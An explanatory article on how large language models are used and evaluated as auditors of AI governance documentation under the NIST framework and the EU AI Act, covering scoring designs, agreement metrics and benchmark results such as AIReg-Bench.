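# Language models as auditors of AI systems: reliability, consistency and vendor differences in governance reviews

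## What a governance review asks, and why language models are being used for it

A governance review of an artificial intelligence (AI) system assesses how an organisation built, documented and oversees that system. The reviewer measures the work against a governance framework, which may be a law, a standard or a voluntary guide. Internal audit teams, consultants and regulators all carry out such reviews. They report findings on whether the organisation meets, partly meets or does not meet each requirement, and give a reason for each finding. In the past few years, researchers and companies have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for the reading and judging. A language model that does this job is called an LLM auditor.

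### Reviewing a system and testing it

An engineer testing software that ranks job applicants feeds it applications, perhaps in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the rankings. A governance reviewer, who does not need to run the software, asks whether the company selling it looked for such differences in ranking, on what data, and what it did about any it found. The reviewer also asks who at the employer can overrule a ranking and whether the logs would let someone reconstruct a disputed decision a year later.

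Reviewers get most of their answers from the technical documentation, the provider's written account of how it designed, trained, tested and oversees the system. They can also use source code and transcripts of staff interviews, but compliance assessors name the documentation as "the most important factor" in their judgement, according to *AIReg-Bench*, a benchmark for LLM auditors (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026).

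Testing and reviewing overlap because test results belong in the documentation, where a reviewer will look for them. But the quality of the documentation doesn't establish whether a system is fair, since a company can document a biased system very well or leave a fair one almost undocumented. A reviewer who sees only the documents also can't directly check whether a test described in them took place. Marino and colleagues therefore distinguish LLM auditors from the benchmark suites that probe a system's behaviour, and treat those suites as a possible companion to document review.

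### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known voluntary framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, training and accountability across the organisation. In Map, the organisation establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure covers analysing, testing and monitoring the risks identified under Map, with tests before deployment and regularly during operation. Manage covers the organisation's response to those risks.

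Each function divides into categories, and these into subcategories, which are the sentences a reviewer works with. One subcategory under Govern is that mechanisms are in place to keep an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. One under Map is that the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Nearly all subcategories describe a desirable state without specifying how much of it is enough.

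The NIST framework deliberately sets no pass mark and offers no certificate. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear, because NIST considers the acceptable level to depend on context. Its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose the subcategories that suit them. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) observes that NIST did not intend the framework to guide anyone in evaluating how far an organisation follows it. The paper therefore provides its own questionnaire of 60 statements under nine topics, with separate rules for scoring. A reviewer who reports that a system scored 3 out of 5 "against NIST" has also added a scale, knowingly or not. Two reviewers with different scales can disagree even if both have read the framework correctly.

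NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* page, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category of the Govern function in version 1.0 concerns diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, so a review needs to state which version it used.

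### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, in force since August 2024, and what it demands depends on risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out four classes:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act prohibits these practices outright. Most uses of AI to detect employees' emotions at work fall here.
- High risk: providers must meet a list of requirements before they put the system on the market. Systems for border control and law enforcement are examples.
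- Transparency risk: people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, or that an image is a deepfake.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act imposes no obligations. An estimate from the time of the proposal put 85% of AI systems in this class.

Governance reviews under the Act mostly concern high-risk AI systems. A system can count as high-risk because it is used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. It can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts, or because it is itself such a product.

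A high-risk review mainly covers Articles 9 to 15. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 9* page summarises as a continuous process. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data the provider uses to train, validate and test the system. Article 11 requires technical documentation. Article 12 deals with automatic logs, Article 13 with the information that deployers (the organisations that use the system) need to use it properly, and Article 14 with human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

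The word "appropriate" is typical of the Act's wording. Unlike the voluntary NIST framework, the Act is compulsory, but it also contains few numbers that a reviewer could check a system against. Technical standards should eventually provide more concrete specifications. Until they do, a reviewer has to judge what would be sufficient for a hiring tool or an exam proctor, and competent reviewers can disagree.

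Article 11 matters most for automation. Under the wording in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, providers must write the documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. Because the Act requires providers to give assessors this information in a written file, a language model can read it.

The formal review is the conformity assessment, which the Act defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements just listed (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page). Usually no outside inspector is involved. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas follow a procedure of "internal control", in which they check their own quality management and examine their own documentation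 against the requirements.

Providers of biometric systems, unlike those of other Annex III systems, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent assessor that a public authority has designated, must examine their quality management system and technical documentation under the European Commission's *Annex VII*. AI in Annex I products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. On all these routes, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess systems in the seven Annex III areas where providers now assess themselves.

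For most Annex III systems, then, the first user of an LLM auditor would be the provider, reviewing its own file. This changes the consequences of an error and who bears them. A provider has reason to choose a demanding reviewer if it wants to find gaps before a regulator does, but a lenient one if it only wants a signature. No outsider checks that choice before the product reaches the market.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for Annex III systems had been 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's other rules began to apply as planned. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules days before that date. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July,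 according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.

For now, an LLM auditor's review of a hiring tool against Articles 9 to 15 is a practice run, with no official decision to compare it to. A model that learned the law from texts written before July 2026 will have learned the wrong dates and some superseded wording. After the reform, the Commission's online copy of Article 43 carried a notice that it did not yet show the amendments.

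### The case for automation

The argument for giving this work to a language model starts with cost. Marino and colleagues collect three estimates for compliance assessments: up to two and a half days of work, EUR 7,500 for each AI system, and up to 17% of the total expense of an AI project. These estimates are only rough guides to the scale of the expense. They come from three publications, so they may not describe the same work, and all date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The European Parliament and Council now describe the burden of compliance as heavier than expected.

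EUR 7,500 is a small sum for a multinational but a greater burden for a start-up with one product and no legal department, which must pay again after each substantial modification. Marino and colleagues cite work suggesting that this imbalance could harm fair competition. Legislators have partly responded through the Digital Omnibus, which lets small and medium-sized firms, and those in the next size category, supply their technical documentation on a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

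Expertise is scarce as well as expensive. When Marino and colleagues looked for people to judge documentation against the Act, they found so few available and willing specialists that they widened the search to people with general legal training. If a model could do even the first reading, specialists could concentrate on the hard cases. The model could also reread the file after every change to the system, which few firms would pay a lawyer to do. Some researchers are testing whether models can estimate compliance from a project's files or sort systems into the Act's risk classes, and others have built chatbots that guide a firm through its own assessment.

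It is less clear how much of the cost a model could remove. Marino and colleagues interviewed compliance professionals, who described the work as a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. Reading the file is only part of that work. The Omnibus recitals attribute the heavier burden to late standards and unfinished national procedures, which no reading tool can supply. A model would most plausibly save money on comparing a long document with a list of requirements.

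A cheap review is useful only if it is reliable, and that depends on the answers to several factual questions. Do a model's scores agree with those of legal experts? Does the same file get the same score when it is reviewed again? When one model gives lower scores than another, is it finding more problems or just applying a stricter standard? Do models from different vendors judge differently, and does a model score systems that use its own vendor's technology more leniently? How often does a finding rely on a quotation or legal duty that does not exist, and how many real gaps does the model miss? Can a provider who expects a machine to read the file write it to get a better verdict?

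### How to compare two reviewers

Several of these questions involve comparing two columns of scores, which can be done in more than one way. In the invented example below, a group of experts and two models, X and Y, each score the documentation of four systems from 1 (compliance very unlikely) to 5 (compliance very likely).

| | Experts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranking | 2 | 1 | 3 |
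| Exam proctoring | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Credit scoring | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Emergency dispatch | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Signed bias** | | −1 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 1 | 1 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Weighted kappa** | | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Signed bias is the average of the model's score minus the experts' score. Model X scores one point too low every time, so its bias is −1, which means it is stricter than the experts. Model Y scores one point too high twice and one point too low twice, so its bias is zero even though it never matches the experts' score. Mean absolute error averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so it is 1 for both models.

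Rank correlation measures only how similarly two sets of scores order the systems. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and measures how far the ranks differ. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of systems and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. X puts the four systems in the experts' order, so S is 0 and the correlation is 1, even though X's score for every system differs from the experts'. Y reverses the first two systems and also the last two, so S is 4 and the correlation is 0.60.

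Weighted kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance. Its common quadratic form is 1 − D/C, where D is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same system, and C is the average squared difference across all pairings of one reviewer's scores with the other's. D is 1 for both models, and C is 3.5 for X and 2.5 for Y, so the kappas are 0.71 and 0.60 respectively. Squaring makes one miss of three points count as much as nine misses of one point. Plain kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, would be −0.23 for X, slightly worse than chance.

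Because C depends on how widely the scores spread, kappa depends on the choice of systems as well as on the reviewer. If the experts had given two systems a 4 and two a 5, and X had again scored each one point lower, C would have fallen to 1.5 and X's kappa to 0.33, even though it would have been exactly as strict as before and ranked the systems just as well. This makes kappas from studies with different material hard to compare directly. All four measures also compare only numbers, and a model can reach the experts' score for a reason that no expert would accept.

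Which model is more useful depends on how the firm uses the scores. If it wants to know which file to repair first, X's scores point to the same file as the experts' scores, but Y's do not. If it approves every system that scores 4 or more, Y's scores lead to the same two approvals as the experts' scores, while X's wrongly exclude credit scoring. Adding one point to each of X's scores reproduces the experts' scores exactly, but no such shift would correct Y's. To find the size of the shift, the firm would need expert scores for at least some of its systems, because X's output does not show it.

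## How an automated review turns documents into scores

Published designs break the review into smaller pieces instead of giving a language model a whole file and a whole law and asking for one number. Software divides the law or other framework into requirements, finds the evidence for each, prompts the model to score how well the evidence matches the requirement, and combines the scores into an overall result. The designer decides much of this before the model reads anything, and a different choice at any step can change the result for the same documents.

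Two designs show the steps in detail. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that compares one description of an AI system with five laws: the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act, the Colorado AI Act and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Bhaladhare (2026) built an audit agent for a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*. The agent reviews an organisation's use of a language model, drawing mainly on the NIST framework and on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

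### Describing the system

PASTA works from a model card, a short structured description that the developer fills in. The card has 23 sections, from the system's name and intended users to its training data, known risks and human oversight. Nearly every section has a suggested length. For human oversight, it is 30 to 45 words to explain who is responsible at each stage, what users can override and when they can step in. The suggested maximums add up to just under 1,000 words, and PASTA has no other evidence about the system.

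Yang and colleagues kept the card short because they built the tool for developers and small teams without legal staff, who may want a review before the system is finished. But with a short card, the model can't tell whether a firm did little or just didn't write much down. The card's 23 sections also leave out automatic logs, which Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires, so a firm with excellent logs has no obvious place to mention them.

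The Washington agent asks for the documents themselves. It asks one specific question for each control (a safeguard or practice that the organisation should have), and the person running the review types an answer and attaches files. For example, it asks who holds the title of AI Model Owner and whether there is a chart of roles to prove it. The agent passes whole PDFs and images to the model, but only the first 8,000 characters (roughly three pages) of a Word document or spreadsheet. If a Word policy first mentions monitoring on page five, the model will score the policy as if it didn't cover monitoring.

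Software faults and clerical errors also affect the scores. During the first trial, the agent sent Word files in a raw form that the model couldn't read, and three controls each received at most 2 out of 5. Bhaladhare checked the documents and found that they merited 3, 3 and 4. Across the trials, seven controls scored too low because the operator had attached the wrong file or none. The model's score was reasonable each time for what it had received, so testing the model alone would not have uncovered either problem.

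### Dividing the framework into requirements

Because laws number and nest their provisions differently, PASTA uses a language model to copy the official text into a uniform table with one row for each paragraph, labelled by law and article. Preparing the EU AI Act, including the relevance ratings described below, took 2.24 minutes and cost $4.44. An optional manual check adds 15 to 20 minutes. An operator could therefore update the list of requirements quickly after an amendment such as the Digital Omnibus.

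This mechanical division keeps all of the text, including the many articles that place no obligations on a provider. In a sample output in the paper, a tool called Crop Health Monitor gets a violation score of 3 out of 5 under Article 3 of an unnamed law because its name might suggest real-time monitoring that the tool doesn't offer. Article 3 lists definitions in the EU AI Act, sets the territorial scope in the GDPR and lists exemptions in the Canadian bill, so a tool's name could hardly violate it in any of the three.

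The NIST framework has 72 subcategories, none of them written as a test, which makes it difficult to choose what to assess. Bhaladhare reduced this material, together with the ISO standards, to 30 controls, five in each of six domains such as data, security and monitoring. Bhaladhare chose this number so that a reviewer could finish in one session of two to three hours and the controls would cover all ten risks in the OWASP LLM Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications.

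Bhaladhare found no dedicated subcategory in the NIST framework for three of those ten risks: leaks of the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, attacks on the databases it searches, and runaway use of computing resources. The agent covers each with a control built from two broader subcategories. These controls are sensible, but they are Bhaladhare's interpretation of NIST. A manager who receives a low score for the confidentiality of hidden instructions and looks up the two cited subcategories will find that neither mentions hidden instructions.

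### Matching requirements with evidence

Comparing every section of a model card with every article of five laws produces thousands of pairs, most of them pointless. A developer's contact details, for instance, have no bearing on an article about risk assessment. PASTA therefore first has a language model rate how much each section helps in judging each article, on a scale from 0 to 5. PASTA skips pairs rated 0 or 1 and sets aside those with inconsistent ratings for a person to review.

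The filter cut 4,907 pairs to 2,204, a reduction of 55%. Yang and colleagues report the reduction as 44.9%, which is actually the share that remained. They built the filter from eight sample cards, and the tool applies it to every later system. If a section was irrelevant for those eight but matters for a later system, the tool never makes the comparison, and the omission isn't visible in the scores. The relevance ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of three lawyers, so the filter is broadly reasonable, but it may still drop important comparisons.

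Bhaladhare used a fixed table, rather than the language model, to select which of the 30 controls apply to a public chatbot, an internal assistant or a financial adviser. If a model made the selection, two reviews of the same kind of system might cover different controls, and nobody could compare their totals. An early version of the table, however, omitted the controls for document databases from reviews of public chatbots, on the mistaken assumption that these chatbots never search one. Bhaladhare added a yes-or-no question that corrected the error for all later reviews.

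### The prompt, the rubric and the reasons

The prompt tells the model what to do and includes a rubric that defines each score. PASTA puts 10 to 15 pairs into each request to the model, Claude Sonnet 4. Yang and colleagues found that with more than 15 pairs, the answers became shorter and less accurate and often left out important details of the law. The model returns a score and a short explanation for each pair. Both tools score from 0 to 5, but the numbers mean quite different things.

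| Score | PASTA: severity of violation | Washington agent: maturity of the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No violation | No evidence of any kind |
| 1 | Minor ambiguity | A claim without any document |
| 2 | Vague or incomplete | A one-off or informal effort |
| 3 | Possible violation | A formal policy, consistently applied |
| 4 | Probable violation | Also measured and tracked over time |
| 5 | Clear violation | Also automated and continuously improved |

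A 5 is the worst score in PASTA and the best in Bhaladhare's Washington agent. The rubrics also differ in what they assess, since PASTA's concerns what the text describes and Bhaladhare's concerns the proof behind it. For example, a firm might clearly state that a recruiter reviews every rejection its hiring tool suggests, but attach no supporting document. That statement could earn a 0 under PASTA's rubric, the best score, but would earn a 1 under Bhaladhare's, the second worst.

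The Washington agent's prompt gives the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the role of expert compliance auditor, along with the control, the control's purpose, the question and the kinds of evidence to expect. The model must answer in a fixed format: a score, two or three sentences justifying it, one strength, one gap and one recommendation. For a score of 0 or 1, it may report no strength. It must name a gap at every score, even when the evidence is complete.

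Bhaladhare also adjusted the prompt after early scores differed from what the author expected. For instance, a file of monitoring data with no alerts set up had scored 3, so a new rule limited such evidence to at most 2. Any rubric needs this tuning, but it means the scores partly reflect one designer's view of good evidence.

A model may apply a written rubric more literally than people do. For two controls, privacy and resistance to attack, the organisation had made a claim but submitted no document. Two human assessors each gave both controls a 3, while the model gave them a 1, as the rubric required. Bhaladhare attributes the difference to the assessors' professional judgement about which claims were plausible. That may be right, but the assessors also had access to all of the organisation's files, and the model did not.

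A prompt can also list what the model should ignore. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, used a language model to score 120 texts about applying the NIST framework at a consumer lender. GPT-5.5 had written these fictional texts in the roles of two kinds of executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system, each dealing with a problem such as an apparent disparity in lending. The scorer had instructions not to reward polish, length, confidence, general fluency in the framework's language, or the mere presence of policies and committees. Full marks required evidence specific to the response.

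The instruction is meant to stop fluent prose from earning marks by itself, but it is unknown whether it worked. Simons and Broniatowski did not score the documents without the instruction for comparison, and they had no human scores to check against. They describe their scoring as diagnostic, not as a validated measurement.

### From many scores to one verdict

Suppose an LLM auditor scores a hiring tool from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each of Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act. It gives the article on human oversight a 1 and the other six a 5, so the mean is 4.4 and the minimum is 1. If the firm approves systems that score 4 or more, the tool passes when the overall score is the mean and fails when it is the minimum, even though the documents and the seven judgements are the same.

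The minimum is closer to the logic of the law. A provider has to meet every requirement, and excellent data governance does not make up for having nobody who can overrule a rejection. Simons and Broniatowski chose the minimum for a similar reason. One of their measures, which they call Governance Translatability, has four parts:

- The person turns the framework's language into work that fits their role.
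- The response makes clear who is responsible for what.
- The work is useful to another level of the organisation.
- It reaches someone with the authority to act.

They treat these as links in a chain, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. All 120 responses received full marks for the first two links, but only 57 did so for the whole chain. If the scores had been averaged, a response with full marks on the first two links and zero on the others would have received 1 out of 2, a middling score for governance that never reaches a decision. For another measure, how well the framework fits the system, they did average the scores of three parts. However, their main tables count only a perfect average as a full fit, which requires full marks on every part, just as using the lowest score would.

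When the overall score is the lowest score on any requirement, a single mistake by the model can decide the verdict. Suppose a system meets every requirement, but the model has an independent one-in-20 chance of wrongly marking down each one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%, with seven requirements and 79% with 30. Someone therefore has to check the lowest scores before acting on them, and a longer checklist will make a careful firm look worse.

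The Washington agent's overall score is the mean of the control scores, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. In a full review of 30 controls, a drop from 5 to 0 on one control lowers the overall score by only 3.3 points out of 100. The report partly makes up for this by listing every control that scored 2 or less, lowest first. PASTA has no formula for an overall result. It displays the individual scores as a coloured grid, and a language model condenses them into written summaries for the whole system, each law and each section of the card. The model therefore also judges what to put first in the overall summary, though users can check this against the grid.

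Bhaladhare tested the agent on three invented organisations: an HR chatbot with patchy governance, a helpdesk assistant whose documents each had one deliberate gap, and a bank's financial adviser with strong controls. They scored 23%, 33% and 71%, which is the intended order. The percentages themselves are less dependable. The helpdesk's domain averages work out at 44%, not 33%, and the thesis also gives the bank an average of 4.03 out of 5, which would be 81%, not 71%.

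The model's score fell within half a point of the two human assessors' average on 73 of the 90 controls, or 81%. The assessors gave the same score as each other on 65, or 72%. The first measure is more lenient, because when one assessor gave a 3 and the other a 4, the model counted as agreeing if it gave either score. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. Both assessors had also seen the range of scores each control was designed to get, which probably drew their scores closer together.

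The operator can change any of the agent's scores before they become final. The operator changed two of the 90, both because of the unreadable Word files. Bhaladhare gives all six possible scores equally prominent buttons to discourage the operator from accepting the model's choice uncritically, but that choice is already selected when the operator sees the buttons.

### Cost and usefulness to practitioners

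Each of three PASTA runs in December 2025 covered all five laws, took 1.5 to 1.8 minutes and cost $2.86 to $3.06. In the one run with a cost breakdown, the EU AI Act accounted for about $1. These figures cover only the computing. Participants in the user study took 28 minutes on average to fill in the model card, and someone then has to read the report and decide what to do about it. The $3 is therefore not directly comparable to the EUR 7,500 estimate for a compliance assessment, which is a different service.

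Twelve developers took part in the study, each with an AI system they had worked on. Ten had built their systems in research projects. They gave the tool a usability score of 73.5, compared with an average of 68 for software in general, and took an average of six and a half minutes to go through a report. They were very confident that they could identify problems (4.73 out of 5) and less confident that they could find ways to fix them (3.91).

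Half of the participants discovered obligations they had not considered before. Seven had described themselves as somewhat familiar with AI regulation, and five of those seven had overlooked major obligations that PASTA flagged. This is good evidence that such a report can make developers think about the law. The study measured clarity and confidence but did not check whether each flagged obligation applied, so it does not show that the reports were right. One participant said that if the tool flagged something, they might simply delete it from the documentation.

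### Questionnaires and benchmark suites

Most automated compliance checkers that a firm can find online do not use language models. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 public tools and found only two that relied on AI. Both are chatbots, and one follows a largely scripted conversation. Eight others are questionnaires that use fixed rules to turn the user's answers into a result, and the remaining two analyse technical material. The table shows which of the Act's articles each kind of tool addresses at all.

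| Kind of tool | Works from | Articles 5 and 6 (prohibited and high-risk uses) | Articles 9 to 15 (duties for high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire (6 tools) | Answers that determine the next question | All six | None |
| Fixed questionnaire (2) | Answers to a set list of questions | Both | One covers Articles 9 to 14 |
| Chatbot (2) | Conversation | Both | Both |
| Technical analysis (2) | Test results or model documentation | Neither | Both, one without Article 12 |

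A firm can use a questionnaire to find out which risk class it probably falls into. Questionnaires mostly don't assess governance, because a few multiple-choice answers can't establish whether a firm's data governance is adequate. The chatbots cover more articles, but Tao and colleagues caution that this coverage may depend on how the user phrases the questions.

The study's findings on vague advice apply only to the questionnaires. Running six invented cases through all eight questionnaires produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this hedging is proper legal caution, but the reports often failed to separate doubt about the law from doubt caused by facts the user had not supplied. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction a reader could carry out. Many of these stated a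 legal duty, which may be all that a tool for classifying risk is meant to provide.

The examples of irreproducible results come from one of the chatbots, a customised version of ChatGPT. Given the same case and prompt, it classified the system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. These are single examples, so they don't establish how often such changes happen.

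A rule-based questionnaire always gives the same result for the same answers, even when that result is wrong. One questionnaire treats all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the Act's ban concerns police use in public places. Every private firm with such a system therefore gets the wrong result unless it misdescribes its product. A second questionnaire avoids this error by asking specifically about police use in public places. None of the 12 tools, with or without AI, checked whether the user's answers were complete and consistent before reaching a conclusion.

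Benchmark suites test the model's behaviour instead of reviewing what its provider wrote. The best-known example for the EU AI Act is COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools in the study, developed by the university ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. According to *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), COMPL-AI translates the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements and links 12 of them to public tests, for example of toxic output or resistance to attack. The other six, including explainability and environmental impact, have no benchmark score. COMPL-AI's developers state that it is not official software for auditing legal compliance. Benchmark scores also can't show whether the organisation using the model has trained anyone to overrule it.

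Test scores need explaining as much as a language model's scores do. At the French bank BNP Paribas, engineers run the tests and managers approve the systems. When a reviewer there asked which tests produced one model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log. Quériaux and colleagues built VERA, a dashboard that links each score to the tests and responses behind it. With the dashboard, ten participants, nearly all AI researchers, correctly answered 42 of 60 factual questions about a test run, compared with 27 of 60 with the raw files. They always used the raw files first, so practice may explain part of the gain. They did worse with the dashboard at counting how many tests had been run, which is harder when the display groups them.

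VERA's overall score, the Trust Factor, is a weighted mean of scores on four requirements, with 35% of the weight on resistance to cyberattack, 25% on toxicity and 20% each on privacy and robustness. Four open-weight models scored between 58.9 and 67.0 out of 100, all in the middle band. About 35 of those points were the same for every model, because the privacy test scanned a fixed set of sample documents instead of the models' output, and a simplified substitute for the robustness test gave all four full marks. Every model scored lowest on resistance to cyberattack, at 0.25 to 0.50 out of 1. If the Trust Factor had been each model's lowest score instead of the weighted mean, the same cut-offs would have put three of the four models in the bottom band.

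## How closely the scores match those of legal experts

A score from an LLM auditor is useful if a competent person reading the same file would give roughly the same score. For the EU AI Act, the main test is AIReg-Bench, in which Marino and colleagues collected compliance scores from people with legal training and measured how closely ten models reproduced them. The best models came close, but agreement was much lower in other comparisons that used different material.

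### The design of AIReg-Bench

Marino and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, because providers publish almost none for real ones and paying experts to write realistic substitutes is too expensive. The excerpts cover eight uses: traffic safety, gas supply, education, exam proctoring, hiring, job termination, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each excerpt deals with one of five articles of the Act: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

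The model first described a system, then came up with ways the system might breach a given article, and finally wrote the excerpt. The instructions called for compliance in a third of the excerpts and a subtle, realistic violation in the rest. Each excerpt had to present the facts without saying whether the system complied.

In one example, a fictional traffic monitor called SafeRoute has a planted fault in that its training data come mostly from affluent central districts. According to the excerpt, which is about 700 words long, outlying areas contain about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underrates hazards there. The provider only partly corrected this and put a warning in the user documentation.

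Six people scored the excerpts: two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student. All listed regulation as a specialism, and two listed AI regulation specifically. After a training session on the Act, they scored excerpts from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and gave written reasons, spending about 20 minutes on each excerpt. Three of the six scored each excerpt, and the median of their scores became the reference. Models were compared with this median rather than with the planted violation, so a model got no credit for finding a fault that the annotators considered harmless.

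The annotators gave SafeRoute a 2 and two 3s. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave it a 3, for much the same reason: the provider had documented the bias carefully but hadn't fixed it.

The annotators also rated how closely each excerpt resembled documentation that a large European company might submit. The median rating was 4 out of 5, and 77% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The excerpts therefore looked credible to lawyers, most of whom did not specialise in AI. Hardly anyone outside the companies that provide AI systems has seen one of their files, so it is harder to know whether the excerpts resemble what those companies will write.

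### Results for ten models

Each model received the same excerpt, system description and article as the annotators, with very similar instructions, but only the annotators could look things up. The table gives the share of excerpts on which each model exactly matched the annotators' median score, and the model's F1 score. For F1, Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and lower scores as non-compliant. F1 is high when a model finds most of the systems that the experts consider compliant and approves few others.

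| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Exact matches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | 60.0% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | 57.5% | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 52.5% | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 46.7% | 0.845 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 53.3% | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | 41.7% | 0.913 |
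| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 38.3% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 40.0% | 0.796 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 44.2% | 0.736 |

These are good results. All ten models beat two simple baselines. A reviewer who gave every excerpt the same score would have a weighted kappa of 0, and one who approved everything would have an F1 of about 0.60, if the medians split between compliant and non-compliant as the individual scores did. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the median on 48 of the 120 excerpts, but by only one point on 41 of them.

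The top three models are too close to rank with confidence, since their exact matches differ by only three excerpts. The order of the lower models depends on the measure. The model o3 matched the experts' exact score less often than any other, yet its F1 equals GPT-5's. Most of its wrong scores must therefore have been on the same side of the line between 3 and 4 as the experts' scores, such as a 1 where the experts gave a 2. A firm could use o3 about as well as GPT-5 to check which articles pass, but not to track small improvements from one score to the next.

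Marino and colleagues also tested two open models trained specially on legal material. The larger, Saul-54B, reached a kappa of 0.596, and the smaller, Saul-7B, reached only 0.183. Both scored below the weakest general-purpose model. Legal training evidently didn't make up for their lower general ability.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Marino and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2025 and last revised it in February 2026, and nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench results for a model released in 2026. Newer models may well do better, but the room for improvement is limited because the people who gave the reference scores disagreed a good deal with one another.

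### Removing the text of the law

In a separate test, Marino and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the article's number, not its text. Its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 and its rank correlation from 0.842 to 0.752. These scores were barely above those of o3 mini, the weakest model in the main comparison, which had the text.

GPT-4o had evidently retained something about the Act, because its scores would otherwise have been far worse. But a reviewer who types "check this against Article 10" into a chatbot is running a weaker test than one who pastes in the article, and the answer will look equally professional. The result covers only one model. A newer one might have learned the law better, though possibly in the wording from before the July 2026 amendments.

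Evidence on recall in newer systems is mixed. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a challenge that tested AI assistants on the Act, using questions their developers had not seen. The best systems scored around 90% or higher, but the worst scored about 30 percentage points below the best. Only two of the five specialised entrants beat both general-purpose models in both rounds of testing. Even the weaker systems wrote answers that sounded expert. An answer to a question about the law is also easier to check than a judgement on whether a file complies with it, because there is usually a provision to cite.

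### What disagreement among experts does to accuracy

The annotators often disagreed with one another. Marino and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like weighted kappa but allows more than two raters. They found an alpha of 0.651, which they call moderate and "too low for drawing strong conclusions".

The worst case was a credit-scoring excerpt under Article 9, which three trained readers scored 1, 5 and 5. The median, 5, counts as the correct answer. A model that answered 1 is therefore off by four points, the largest possible error, and weighted kappa squares it. Yet that model agreed with one of the three readers, and the correct answer would have been 1 if someone who shared that reader's view had replaced either of the other two.

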